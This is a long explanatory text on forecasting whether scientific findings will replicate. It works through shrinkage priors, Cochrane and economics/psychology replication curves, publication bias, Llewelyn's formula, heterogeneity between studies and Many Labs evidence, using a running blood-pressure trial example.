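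Under this model the median trial had 13% power, and a result that just reaches significance typically overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7. Van Zwet and colleagues stress that researchers did not necessarily plan these trials badly. A trial can have 90% power for the benefit its planners hoped for but very little power for the smaller benefit the treatment provides.

Here is the blood pressure finding under all three priors, with a repeat of the same size:

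| | Flat prior | Bell curve, variance 2 | Four-part Cochrane mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of the true effect | 2.5 mmHg | 1.67 mmHg | 1.7 mmHg |
| True effect is positive | 99.4% | 98% | 97% |
| Same sign again | 96% | 90% | 89% |
| Significant again | 65% | 41% | 43% |

The single bell curve approximates the mixture well here, but not for much stronger results. It removes a third of every estimate, so it would shrink an estimated reduction of 5 mmHg to 3.3. The mixture would shrink it only to about 4.3, because an estimate that large probably comes from the minority of treatments with large effects.

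Replication teams use a rough form of shrinkage when they choose sample sizes. According to *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values*, some projects reduce the original estimate by 25% or 50% before doing the power calculation. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* chose sample sizes that would give 90% power to detect two thirds of each original effect, and its samples were on average 3.5 times as large as the originals. A fixed cut is simple, but it shrinks a result with p = 0.04 by the same proportion as one with p = 0.00001.

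### What the Cochrane trials imply

van Zwet and Goodman turned the same idea into a forecast, using 45,955 z-values from the Cochrane database. For an original with p = 0.05, their model gives a 29% chance that a same-sized repeat will be significant in the same direction, where the flat prior gives 50%. The forecast does not pass 80% until the original z-value is almost 4.

Nobody repeated these trials, so the 29% is a model's estimate of what would happen if someone exactly repeated a random trial from the database with p = 0.05. It is reliable only if the trials' original estimates were unbiased and the fitted mixture describes the true effects well. The model's estimate of average power, 29%, is close to the 30% of results in the database that are significant, but this agreement shows only that the model fits the data it came from. Van Zwet and Goodman also acknowledge that the database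 may contain some publication bias, meaning that significant results were more likely to be included.

At p = 0.05, the model gives a 93% probability that the original estimate has the correct sign, but the true effect is usually small compared with the standard error. A team would therefore need more than 16 times the original sample to have an 80% chance of a significant result in a replication. Assuming a flat prior, the team would calculate that it needed only about four times the original sample.

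### Forecast curves for other fields

In August 2026, two economists extended this approach to fields where journals clearly favour significant results. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, prove a theorem about published findings with a given p-value. Write z for the original z-value (ignoring its sign), θ for the true signal-to-noise ratio and g(θ) for how common each ratio is in the field. The chance of a significant replication at the original sample size is

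r(p) = ∫ Φ(θ − 1.96) φ(z − θ) g(θ) dθ / ∫ φ(z − θ) g(θ) dθ,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Φ(θ − 1.96) is the chance that the repeat is significant in the original direction if the true ratio is θ. The formula averages this chance over every possible θ, with the most weight on ratios that are common in the field and that often produce the observed z. Two-sided p-values don't reveal the direction of an effect, so g gives each positive ratio the same weight as its negative counterpart. A flat g leads back to 0.65 for the blood pressure trial, and a bell curve with variance 2 leads to 0.41.

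The hard part is estimating g. Vu and Faridani use a method that the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy published in 2019. It assumes that the sizes of true effects and the standard errors each follow a gamma distribution (a flexible family of skewed curves), that the two are independent, and that the chance of publication depends on the z-value. It then finds the distributions that best fit the published results of the original studies, so it needs no replications.

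They applied it to the original studies from three replication projects: 18 laboratory experiments in economics, 73 psychology studies and 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The table shows their estimates beside those from medicine.

| Original p-value | Economics | Psychology | Social science | Cochrane trials | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
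| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0.005 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| p-value needed for 0.80 | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | about 0.0001 | 0.0016 |

Crossing the 0.05 significance threshold makes little difference to whether a finding will replicate. A finding with p = 0.05 is three to six percentage points more likely to replicate than one with p = 0.10. To have an 80% chance, a finding needs a p-value near or below 0.0001. Between 10% and 33% of the findings in the three collections had one that low.

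These averages combine findings with very different chances of replicating. Among social science findings with p = 0.05, an estimated 77% have less than a 5% chance of replicating at the original sample size, compared with 20% in economics. The economics and social science curves are each based on about twenty studies and an assumed shape for the distribution of true effects, so they are not reliable to two decimal places. The model predicted the results of actual replications about as well as prediction markets did, which gives it some outside support.

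For larger collections, Vu and Faridani drop the gamma assumption and estimate the shape of g from the data. They applied this version to 21,740 test results from 684 articles in leading economics journals. At p = 0.05, it gives 0.34 for randomized trials and between 0.43 and 0.50 for studies that look for natural experiments in existing data. A "repeat" of such a study is usually hypothetical and means drawing a new sample of the same size from the same population under the same policies.

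A very different dataset gives a similar result for medicine. In *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) analysed 326,060 z-values from abstracts in MEDLINE, the main database of medical journal articles. Because few of the abstracts report non-significant results, they discarded every z-value below 2.1 and inferred the missing part of the distribution from the remaining 247,447. For findings just above the significance threshold, the estimated chance that a repeat study would be significant is about 25%.

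Chen and colleagues use the example of a trial of a treatment to clear MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, from patients' bodies. The trial reported a 30% lower hazard of infection, with an absolute z-value of 2.22. They estimate a 31% to 33% chance that an exact repeat would be significant in the same direction, compared with 57% under the flat prior. They shrink the z-value to between 1.39 and 1.49, which corresponds to a hazard reduction of about 20%.

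These ranges allow for uncertainty about the prior, which most shrinkage methods ignore. Even with a quarter of a million z-values, the uncertainty is considerable for some questions. For example, with almost no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, the share of studies with at least 80% power could be anywhere from 5% to 21%.

### Why publication bias can drop out

Vu and Faridani's formula contains no term for publication bias, although people often blame failed replications on journals that reject null results.

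The forecast already takes the p-value into account. Journals that prefer low p-values change how many results readers see at each p-value, but not the share of those results that would replicate. Suppose researchers in a field produce 1,000 results with p = 0.05, and 250 of them would replicate. If journals publish 90% of these results, readers see 900, of which 225 would replicate. If journals publish 10%, readers see 100, of which 25 would replicate, so the share is 25% in both cases.

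An earlier example shows that the winner's curse can occur without publication bias either. In *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?*, Vu (2022) simulated studies with a true effect of 2.5 and a standard error of 1. The average published estimate was 2.50 when journals published everything, 2.99 when they published only significant results, and 1.87 when they were five times as likely to publish a non-significant result as a significant one. But the average *significant* estimate was 2.99 in all three cases, and so the replication rate of significant findings was also the same.

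The argument assumes that publication can depend on the size of the z-value but not on its sign, that every z-value has some chance of being published, and that publication doesn't depend on anything else related to the true effect. The last assumption fails if editors can tell plausible hypotheses from silly ones and reject more of the silly ones. Published findings with p = 0.05 will then replicate more often than unpublished ones with the same p-value.

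The reported p-value also has to come from a single planned test, not from p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. Vu and Faridani point out that nudging a p-value from 0.06 to 0.049 hardly matters, because the forecasts at those two values are nearly the same, but this is only the mildest kind of p-hacking. A researcher who tries 20 independent analyses of a useless treatment has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. Anyone who reads the best of those p-values as if it came from a single planned test will be far too optimistic.

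According to Chen and colleagues, selection does not harm a forecast that uses the correct prior if each team runs one experiment and drops the hypothesis when the result is not significant. But if teams repeat the same experiment until it works, even useless treatments eventually produce a publishable result, and the forecast needs a further correction.

Publication bias still matters for estimating the prior. Most results on weak effects are missing from the MEDLINE z-values, so an analyst who did not correct for this would wrongly conclude that weak effects are rare. Chen and colleagues estimate that significant results are roughly 7 to 25 times as likely to appear in an abstract as non-significant ones.

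### Llewelyn's formula

Huw Llewelyn proposes a way to get similarly low forecasts without any shrinkage. It is the formula behind the 28% forecast for p = 0.05 in his exchange with Deborah Mayo. Llewelyn (2025), in *Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication*, which he has since revised, keeps the flat prior and gives the chance of a significant same-sized repeat as

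Φ(z/√2 − 1.96).

The standard flat-prior formula is Φ((z − 1.96)/√2), so the only difference is that Llewelyn does not divide the 1.96 by √2.

Llewelyn starts from the usual predictive distribution, which he argues already includes the new study's sampling error. He thinks using that study's standard error again to set the significance threshold would count the error twice and exaggerate the chance of success, so he measures the new estimate against the combined standard error of both studies. He also defends the flat prior, arguing that real measurements come in small steps, such as 0.01 mmHg, and that a limited number of steps can all have the same probability without mathematical paradox.

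Llewelyn's formula correctly gives a flat-prior probability of 28%, but this is the probability that the new trial's p-value will be at most 0.0056, not at most 0.05. The original estimate is 1.96 mmHg, and with 100 patients in each trial, the combined standard error is 1.41 mmHg. Llewelyn therefore requires the new estimate to reach 1.96 × 1.41 = 2.77 mmHg. But the team that runs the new trial will calculate its p-value from its own estimate and its own standard error of 1 mmHg, so a reduction of 1.96 mmHg will give p = 0.05, and a reduction of 2.77 mmHg will give p = 0.0056.

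The standard formula includes both the new study's sampling error, which affects where the estimate will land, and its standard error, which determines how large an estimate has to be for significance. A forecast needs both, and because they have separate effects, the formula doesn't count anything twice.

The mistake is easiest to see with an infinitely large repeat, which succeeds whenever the true effect has the original sign. If the original result has p = 0.05, the flat prior gives this a probability of 0.975. Llewelyn's formula for significance gives 0.5, because it still requires the true effect to be at least 1.96 times the original standard error. His separate formula for agreement in sign gives 0.975, but the two formulas should agree here because the criteria are the same in an infinitely large trial. He also writes that a repeat just over four times the original size would have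 an 80% chance of significance at p = 0.05. For an original result with that p-value, his formula never exceeds 50%, however large the repeat, and it reaches 80% only if the original trial is four times larger too.

Llewelyn's main evidence is how well the formula fits the Cochrane figures. Those figures come from van Zwet and Goodman's model, although he treats them as observed frequencies, so he is comparing two calculations. Shrinkage explains why they agree. At p = 0.05, the bell-curve prior with variance 2 leaves the threshold at 1.96 and lowers the centre of the predictive distribution to 1.31, so the threshold is 0.51 standard deviations above the centre. Llewelyn leaves the centre at 1.96 and raises the threshold to 2.77, which is 0.57 standard deviations above the centre, so the area beyond the threshold is nearly the same.

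| Original p-value | Same size: Cochrane model | Same size: bell-curve prior | Same size: Llewelyn | Unlimited: Cochrane model | Unlimited: bell-curve prior | Unlimited: Llewelyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

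For replications the same size as the original study, Llewelyn's formula matches the Cochrane model even more closely than the single bell curve does. It could serve as a rule of thumb for medical trials, but it is inaccurate for larger replications, which replicators usually prefer.

Llewelyn also tests the formula on the Open Science Collaboration's psychology studies. The average p-value of 97 originals was 0.028, for which the formula predicts a 34% replication rate, and the observed rate was 36%. This is a weak test, because the formula's prediction for the average p-value can differ from the average of its predictions for each study. If 55% of the originals had p = 0.05 and 45% had p = 0.0001, the average p-value would still be 0.028, but the formula would predict a 51% replication rate. The actual p-values did vary widely, with 44% at or below 0.005 in the subset that Vu and Faridani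 used. The formula also assumes that replications use the original sample size, whereas the Collaboration chose its sample sizes to give high power. With 97 studies, the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate runs from 27% to 46%, so many other formulas would also fit the result.

### Treating findings as simply true or false

Miller's aggregate rate comes from a simpler model, which ignores the size of effects and sorts hypotheses into true and false ones. With a separate power for the repeats, the model gives

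replication rate = share of true findings × power of the repeat + share of false findings × error rate.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, applies it to psychology before the field's recent reforms. Suppose 10% of the hypotheses that researchers test are true, original studies have 35% power, and the significance level is 0.05. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, the 100 true ones yield 35 significant results and the 900 false ones yield 45. The share of true findings among the significant ones is therefore 35/80, or 44%. If the repeats have 75% power, the replication rate is

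0.44 × 0.75 + 0.56 × 0.05 = 0.36.

Unlike Miller's formula, this one counts false positives in either direction. Counting only those in the same direction as the original finding would halve the error rate and lower the result to 34%.

The Open Science Collaboration's replication rate was also 36%, but this match is weak evidence that 10% is the right share of true hypotheses. Pollanen acknowledges that nobody can observe that share and that other inputs fit about as well. With 15% true hypotheses and 25% power, the model gives 38%. Across all the inputs in Pollanen's calculations, the predicted rate ranges from 20% to 62%.

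The model treats every significant result alike, which loses information about a single finding. A forecaster can recover some of this information by using the exact z-value. In the first section, a Bayes factor of 23 raised the blood pressure treatment's chance of working from 10% to 72%. If a working treatment has an effect of exactly 2.5 mmHg, the repeat has 71% power, and the forecast chance of replication is about one half. That is still optimistic, because it assumes that the original estimate was exactly right. With a prior that covers a range of effect sizes, the forecaster doesn't have to assume that the effect is either 2.5 mmHg or zero.

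### How a repeat changes the picture

The same models show how much a forecaster should learn from the outcome of a repeat. Vu and Faridani call a true effect "near-null" if a same-sized repeat would have less than a 5% chance of significance in the effect's direction. This corresponds to a true effect of less than 0.315 standard errors. Let q be the probability of a near-null effect after the original study, r the overall chance of a significant replication, and r₀ that chance if the effect is near-null. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a near-null effect becomes

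q × r₀ / r after a success, and q × (1 − r₀) / (1 − r) after a failure.

For an economics experiment with p = 0.05, q is 0.16. A successful replication lowers q to 0.02, because near-null effects almost never produce one. A failed replication raises q only to 0.21, because failure already had a probability of 75%.

In social science, a finding with p = 0.05 has a 76% probability of being near-null. That probability falls to 21% after a successful replication and rises to 82% after a failed one. Even after one successful replication of the same size, a social science finding would still be more likely to be near-null than an economics finding that nobody had repeated.

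The blood pressure finding has a smaller p-value, and under the bell-curve prior it has only about a 4% probability of being near-null. A significant replication would reduce that to about 0.3%, and a non-significant one would raise it to about 7%.

These calculations use only whether the replication succeeded or failed. Its estimate of the effect is more informative, and a narrow failure can strengthen a finding. In an earlier example, a repeat with 100 patients found a reduction of 1.8 mmHg with p = 0.07, which counts as a failure. Combining that estimate with the original and the prior raises the best estimate of the true effect from 1.67 to 1.72 mmHg and lowers the probability of a near-null effect from 4% to about 1%.

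### Which studies to compare with

When the original result has p = 0.05, the predicted chance that a same-sized replication will succeed ranges from 10% for social science experiments in two famous journals to 50% for some economic studies of existing data. The choice of comparison studies can therefore affect the forecast more than anything in the original paper.

Sample size explains much of the variation between fields. In Vu and Faridani's data, the replication probability at p = 0.05 rises steadily with the logarithm of the typical sample size, because the same true effect produces a higher signal-to-noise ratio in a larger sample. Economics studies that use existing data show more signs of p-hacking than randomized trials do, but their just-significant findings are more likely to replicate because their samples are much larger. A small laboratory experiment is therefore better compared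 with other small experiments than with a large survey on the same subject.

Unusually large trials cause another problem. Van Zwet and Goodman express their prior in standard errors, on the grounds that researchers enrol more patients when they expect a smaller effect. That may be true on average, but with 10,000 patients the blood pressure trial would have a standard error of 0.1 mmHg. A prior variance of 2 in standard-error units would then imply that true effects are typically around 0.14 mmHg instead of 1.4 mmHg, even though enrolling more patients does not weaken the treatment. A prior in mmHg makes more sense when a trial is large for reasons other than a small expected effect, such as generous funding.

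A broad comparison group can hide important differences. Pollanen gives the example of a field with 80% power in which half the hypotheses come from a speculative area where 2% are true and half from an established area where 18% are true. Among significant findings, about 25% of the speculative ones and 78% of the established ones are true. Across both areas, 64% of significant findings are true, the same as in a uniform field with 10% true hypotheses. But 64% is far too high a forecast for a single finding from the speculative area and too low for one from the established area. Pollanen concludes that the mixture also lowers the field's overall reliability, because 25% and 78% average 51%. That average gives both areas equal weight, although the established one produces nearly three times as many significant findings.

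Narrowing the group of studies helps only while enough remain to estimate a prior, and the choice of statistical model can matter as much as the choice of group. Replication Index's *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences* analysed 222 significant findings from two large replication projects with z-curve, a method that estimates power from the significant z-values alone. Z-curve gave just-significant findings a 54% chance of replicating at the original sample size, more than twice Vu and Faridani's figure for psychology. It predicted that 68% of all 222 findings would replicate, but only 42% did, even though the replications often used larger samples. Replication Index attributes the gap to smaller true effects in the replications. Some of it may come from the method, since Chen and colleagues found in simulations that z-curve's confidence intervals missed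 the true value too often.

Some statisticians object to treating a trial as a random draw from a database. Van Zwet and colleagues expect this objection from both frequentists, who may say that the other trials concern other treatments, and Bayesians, who may say that real prior knowledge is richer than a broad average. They suggest that a forecaster treat the database figure as a minimum when there are good reasons for optimism about a treatment, and as a maximum when there are reasons for doubt.

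Good reasons to expect a larger effect can change the forecast a lot. Suppose earlier trials of closely related drugs suggest a bell curve of true effects centred at 5 mmHg instead of zero, again with a variance of 2. The best estimate of the blood pressure treatment's effect then rises from 2.5 to 3.3 mmHg, and the chance that a repeat trial finds a significant effect rises from 41% to 86%.

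## Allowing for differences between the original and the repeat

The forecasts so far assume an exact replication. They are too confident if the treatment may work better or worse in a second hospital than in the first, especially when the repeat is large.

### A separate true effect for each study

Suppose the treatment's true effect varies between hospitals in a bell curve around a common mean, with a standard deviation (heterogeneity) of h. A study's estimate can then differ from that mean because its hospital is unusual, which adds a variance of h², and because its sample is unusual, which adds s₁² for the original and s₂² for the repeat.

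The forecast has to allow for h twice. The treatment may work unusually well in the original hospital, which makes the original result a poorer guide to the common mean. The next hospital may be unusual too, so even someone who knew the common mean exactly would not know the true effect there. Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, built their forecasts on this model. With a flat prior, the predictive distribution is still centred on the original estimate, but its variance grows to

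s₁² + s₂² + 2h².

For the blood pressure trial with h = 0.8 mmHg, this lowers the chance of a significant repeat only from 65% to 62%.

The shrinkage prior from the previous section had a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. If the forecaster now places it on the common mean, the original estimate is multiplied by

k = 2 / (2 + s₁² + h²) = 2 / (2 + 1 + 0.64) = 0.55,

compared with 0.67 before. Shrinkage is stronger because part of the 2.5 mmHg may reflect a favourable hospital as well as a lucky sample. The predictive distribution for another 100 patients has

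mean = k × 2.5 = 1.37,

variance = k × (s₁² + h²) + h² + s₂² = 0.90 + 0.64 + 1 = 2.54.

Its standard deviation is 1.59 mmHg, so

same-sign probability = Φ(1.37 / 1.59) = 0.81,

significant-replication probability = Φ((1.37 − 1.96) / 1.59) = 0.36.

Without heterogeneity, these were 0.90 and 0.41. The lower centre alone would reduce the second figure to 0.32, but the figure falls only slightly because the wider spread puts more of the curve above the significance threshold.

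| Heterogeneity (mmHg) | Same sign again | Significant again | Significant again with unlimited patients | Patients for an 80% chance of significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 41% | 98% | 494 |
| 0.4 | 87% | 39% | 95% | 726 |
| 0.8 | 81% | 36% | 87% | about 3,800 |
| 1.2 | 73% | 33% | 76% | impossible |

These figures are too high because they treat the whole variance of 2 as variance in the common mean. It originally described the true effects of individual trials, so some of it would be heterogeneity. If heterogeneity accounts for 0.64 of the 2, the common mean has a variance of only 1.36, and the chance of a significant repeat at h = 0.8 is 30% instead of 36%.

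### Why more patients cannot remove the doubt

With h = 0.8, no sample size can raise the chance of a significant repeat above 87%. Unlimited patients would eliminate the new study's sampling error and cut the predictive variance from 2.54 to 1.54. The remaining variance would be the same however many patients the new hospital planned to enroll, because it comes from uncertainty about the common mean (0.90) and about how the new hospital differs from that mean (0.64).

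A trial with unlimited patients succeeds whenever the treatment truly lowers blood pressure in the hospital where the trial is run. Given the original result, there is a 93% chance that the treatment works on average across hospitals, but only an 87% chance that it works in the next one. Even if earlier trials had established that the average reduction across hospitals was exactly 1.37 mmHg, the chance that the treatment works in the next hospital would be only 96%, because it would raise blood pressure in about 4% of hospitals.

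If the true effect varies between hospitals, two sufficiently large trials will nearly always differ significantly, even when both find a worthwhile benefit. *Replicability* (2025) therefore argues that testing for zero difference between the trials' effects has little value, and that replicators should test whether the effect exceeds a threshold of relevance. With a threshold of 1 mmHg, the true effect in the next hospital has a 62% chance of exceeding it, compared with 79% without heterogeneity.

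### Choosing h when only one study exists

A single study is not enough to estimate h. An estimate of 2.5 mmHg could come from a treatment that lowers blood pressure by that much everywhere, or from one that lowers it by 1 mmHg on average but works better in the patients at the hospital studied.

A forecaster can choose h by considering what range of true effects is believable. In this model, the true effects at 95% of hospitals lie within 1.96 × h of the common mean. With h = 0.8 and a common mean of 1.37, the range is −0.2 to 2.9 mmHg. A cardiologist who thinks the treatment must help at least a little everywhere would choose a smaller h. Pawel and Held reasoned similarly about experiments whose results they had converted to correlations. They judged that the true correlations in close repeats should not spread over much more than 0.3, conventionally a medium-sized effect, which gave them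 an h of 0.08 on their scale.

Pawel and Held then checked that value against 497 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) from the journal *Psychological Bulletin*. About a third of these had a smaller h. They considered this reasonable, since ordinary meta-analyses combine studies that were never meant to be copies of one another. By contrast, an h estimated from projects in which many laboratories run the same experiment with shared materials may be too small for a repeat that changes the materials.

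Many surveys report heterogeneity as I², the share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences rather than sampling error. Researchers often call 25% small, 50% medium and 75% large. For 100-patient blood pressure trials with h = 0.8, I² would be 0.64 / 1.64, or 39%. With 400 patients per trial it would be 72%, although the treatment's effect would vary no more. A forecaster who takes an I² from a survey therefore has to convert it to h using the sample sizes of the studies it came from.

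It makes sense to try several values of h and report how the forecast changes. In the table above, the choice of h changes the forecast only a little for a repeat with 100 patients, but a lot for a very large one.

The forecaster should also read both study protocols, because a summary may leave out important differences. The research-methods blog Data Colada gives an example from a critique of a replication project. An original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the repeat asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. The blogger had not known about such differences, which neither the project's article nor its supplement mentioned. The replicators disputed that they explained the results, but a reader who assumed a close copy would have chosen too small an h. (When the new population is deliberately different, a larger h is not enough,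 because the average effect may shift too.)

### How much true effects vary in close repeats

The best measurements of how much effects vary between samples come from psychology's Many Labs projects and similar collaborations, in which many laboratories run the same experiments from a common plan. The first Many Labs project ran 16 experiments in 36 samples of participants. The second ran 28 experiments, and 11 of them showed significant heterogeneity. Heterogeneity was above 0.20 in only one experiment and near or slightly above 0.10 in eight others.

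*Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size* (Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen, 2020) combined 13 such projects, which had measured 68 effects. Heterogeneity was not significant for 48 of the effects, and was most likely zero to small for 49. The paper concluded that minor changes in participants and setting are unlikely to explain why close repeats disagree.

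The tests had good power to detect medium or large heterogeneity but on average only 43% power to detect small heterogeneity. About 29 of the 68 tests would have been significant if every effect had small heterogeneity, and three or four if none had any. Twenty were significant, so a fair share of the effects probably vary, mostly by modest amounts.

Blakeley McShane and several co-authors instead argue from such data that if heterogeneity appears even when laboratories share a protocol, it must be widespread in psychology. McShane accepts that it should be much smaller in shared-protocol projects than in ordinary meta-analyses. In surveys of ordinary meta-analyses, the typical I² counts as large in psychology but small in medicine.

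Data Colada quotes a stronger claim, made by the psychologists Judd and Kenny in 2019, that heterogeneity may lead even a large study to find a result in the opposite direction from the original. They also questioned how much faith to place in a single repeat. The blog distinguishes heterogeneity between studies that look different from heterogeneity between studies that look identical. The Many Labs evidence mostly concerns studies that look identical, and for those Judd and Kenny's warning seems too strong. It is more convincing when the repeat has changed the materials or the population.

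A difference between the original and the repeat can be obvious in hindsight, as in an experiment on "anchoring" in the first Many Labs project. Participants saw a number and then estimated the height of Mount Everest, but an arbitrary number has little influence on people who already know the answer. Americans' estimates were typically far from the true height, while participants at some sites abroad were only a few metres off.

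Heterogeneity also tends to grow with the size of the effect. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two, and measurement error may explain part of it. If the true correlation between two traits is 0.5, three laboratories whose measures differ in reliability might find correlations of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. If the true correlation is zero, all three will find zero apart from sampling error. Several famous effects in these projects turned out to be close to zero and so had little room to vary, which partly explains the low average heterogeneity. A forecaster who expects a large effect should probably choose a larger h than this average suggests.

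### What each adjustment gained

Pawel and Held tested whether shrinkage and heterogeneity improve forecasts of real replications. They used 143 pairs of original and repeat studies from four projects and predicted each repeat's estimate from the original estimate and the two sample sizes. One forecast used a flat prior and assumed no heterogeneity. The others added heterogeneity, shrinkage or both.

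Their shrinkage uses no information from other studies in the field. It estimates the prior variance from the original result itself, which leads to

k = 1 − (s₁² + h²) / b²,

or zero if that is negative. For the blood pressure trial, k is 0.84 without heterogeneity and 0.74 with h = 0.8, and the chance of a significant repeat is 54% or 47%. These forecasts are higher than the 41% and 36% from the prior with variance 2, because a single estimate of 2.5 mmHg makes large effects look common.

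The table compares the number of significant repeats with the number each method predicted.

| Project | Pairs | Significant repeats | Flat prior | Heterogeneity only | Shrinkage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 18 | 11 | 15.0 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| Experimental philosophy | 31 | 23 | 27.8 | 26.5 | 26.2 | 24.1 |
| Psychology | 73 | 24 | 55.4 | 53.5 | 49.2 | 45.9 |
| Social science | 21 | 13 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 17.6 |
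| All four | 143 | 71 | 118 | 113 | 108 | 100 |

Shrinkage did more than heterogeneity to correct these counts, but heterogeneity did more to correct the prediction intervals. In economics and philosophy, the flat prior's 95% intervals contained 83% or 84% of the new estimates. Adding heterogeneity raised this to 94%, while shrinkage alone made almost no difference. In psychology and social science, the flat prior's intervals contained 67% to 70% of the new estimates. Shrinkage alone raised this to 75% or 76%, and both together raised it to between 88% and 95%.

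The forecasts for the philosophy and economics projects were then reasonably good, but those for psychology and social science were still poor. In both of those projects, the combined method's forecasts of significance had a larger average squared error than always answering 50% would have had. In psychology, the method predicted nearly twice as many significant repeats as there were.

Pawel and Held found that a larger h would have fitted the psychology and social science data better, but this does not prove that true effects varied more in those fields. Random differences between settings should make some repeats surprisingly strong and others surprisingly weak. In these two projects, most of the repeat estimates that fell outside their prediction intervals were too low, which suggests that shrinkage did not fully correct the inflation in the original estimates. Raising h to cover these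 misses would hide that bias, whereas a prior built from the whole field would address it more directly.

### Testing against a null hypothesis that varies

The null hypothesis in an ordinary significance test is that the true effect is exactly zero in every experiment. *How to Tell When a Result Will Replicate* (Costello and Watts, 2022) instead uses a null hypothesis in which the true effect averages zero but varies from one experiment to another. A result is then significant only if sampling error and variation between experiments would together be unlikely to produce an effect that large.

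For a large sample, the adjusted test divides the estimate by √(s₁² + h²) instead of the usual s₁. In the blood pressure trial with h = 0.8, this lowers the z-value from 2.5 to 2.5 / 1.28 = 1.95 and raises the p-value from 0.012 to 0.051.

In an ordinary test, even a reduction of 0.1 mmHg becomes significant if the trial has enough patients. But with the varying null, a true reduction of less than 1.96 × 0.8 = 1.57 mmHg is not expected to reach significance at any sample size, because differences between hospitals could easily produce it.

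Costello and Watts applied the test to the first Many Labs project. About 10% of the results with an ordinary p-value below 0.00001 were no longer significant under this test. They also used the results of some experiments to predict the outcomes of others on the same effect, and the predicted replication probabilities correlated strongly with the observed replication rates.

The test's main weakness is that it needs a value for h, and a researcher with a surprising new result has no similar experiments to estimate it from. Many Labs could estimate h because dozens of sites ran each experiment. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues found a correlation between effect size and heterogeneity, which raises another problem. If effects that average zero vary very little, an h estimated from real effects makes the null hypothesis too broad, and the test will dismiss too many results.

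A non-significant result in this test means that one hospital's result is weak evidence about the average hospital. The treatment may still have worked in the original hospital.

### Do more repeats settle the question?

In *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, an April 2026 preprint, Buzbas and Devezer argue that even a very large number of repeats may not settle whether a finding is replicable.

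They point out that a theory usually leaves many details of an experiment open, such as the wording of questions or the choice of participants. Each way of filling in the details is a version of the experiment with its own chance of success. Let μ be the average chance across all versions, and let ρ measure how much the chance varies between them, from 0 (not at all) to 1. If researchers run m repeats of one randomly chosen version, the variance of the observed success rate, as an estimate of μ, is

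μ(1 − μ) × [1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m].

As m grows, the first term in the brackets approaches zero, but the second approaches ρ. More repeats therefore measure the chosen version more precisely without showing how typical it is. Buzbas and Devezer compare this to rereading a single thermometer, which can't show that the thermometer runs hot.

They illustrate the problem with two findings whose average success rates are 80% and 20%. With 50 exact repeats of each, the observed rates would usually fall between 70% and 90% for the first and between 10% and 30% for the second, so the two are easy to tell apart. If the repeats are inexact, with ρ = 0.15, the ranges widen to 46–100% and 0–54% and overlap.

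The mathematics is right, and so is the premise that exact replications are rare. In one study cited as evidence, five centres received identical reagents, cell lines and protocols for testing drugs, yet their dose-response estimates differed by up to 200-fold.

The premise that all the repeats share one version is much weaker. Buzbas and Devezer acknowledge that replication projects don't work this way, because each laboratory fills in the details itself. If every repeat draws its own version, the variance is μ(1 − μ)/m, which shrinks towards zero as m grows. Fifty laboratories could then tell an 80% finding from a 20% finding as easily as with exact repeats.

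Buzbas and Devezer reply that a list of successes and failures, with one result per version, contains no information about ρ, so researchers cannot tell from it how much the versions differ. That is true, but researchers also know whether the laboratories recruited their own participants and chose their own procedures. The difficult cases are those in which laboratories work separately but share something important, such as one set of stimuli.

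The Open Science Collaboration's 100 psychology repeats tested 100 different findings and were run by different teams, so they had no common version to share. Buzbas and Devezer calculate that these repeats carried as much information as nine exact ones, but this assumes that ρ is 0.10 and that their shared-version model applies. The observed rate of 36% is a reasonably precise estimate of an average, although, as they rightly say, we can't tell from it whether the failures came from false positives or from small true effects.

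Their example from real data is Many Labs 4, which repeated an experiment on whether thoughts of death strengthen people's attachment to their own culture. Some laboratories followed advice from the original authors, and others designed their own versions. Only one of the 17 laboratories in the main analysis replicated the finding. Buzbas and Devezer estimate ρ at 0.37 from the repeats alone, a value that would make it almost impossible to judge the finding's replicability.

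That estimate treats all the variation between the laboratories' results as real, including the part due to sampling error. The paper mentions this omission and describes the analysis as diagnostic, but the omission has a large effect. With about 93 participants per laboratory, sampling error alone would give the results a standard deviation of about 0.21, and the observed standard deviation was 0.25. If the laboratories had run exact repeats of a study of an effect that does not exist, the same method would have produced a ρ of about 0.33 instead of the correct value of zero.

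Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues analysed Many Labs 4 in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* (2023), using a model that separates sampling error from real differences. They tried 45 ways of deciding which participants and laboratories to include, and none gave evidence that the effect varied between laboratories. When they also varied the priors, two of 180 analyses gave such evidence. Most of the analyses favoured no effect, so the project was poorly suited to testing for variation. The Center for Open Science's account of the project calls it largely uninformative about whether the original authors' advice helps, because the effect did not appear under any conditions.

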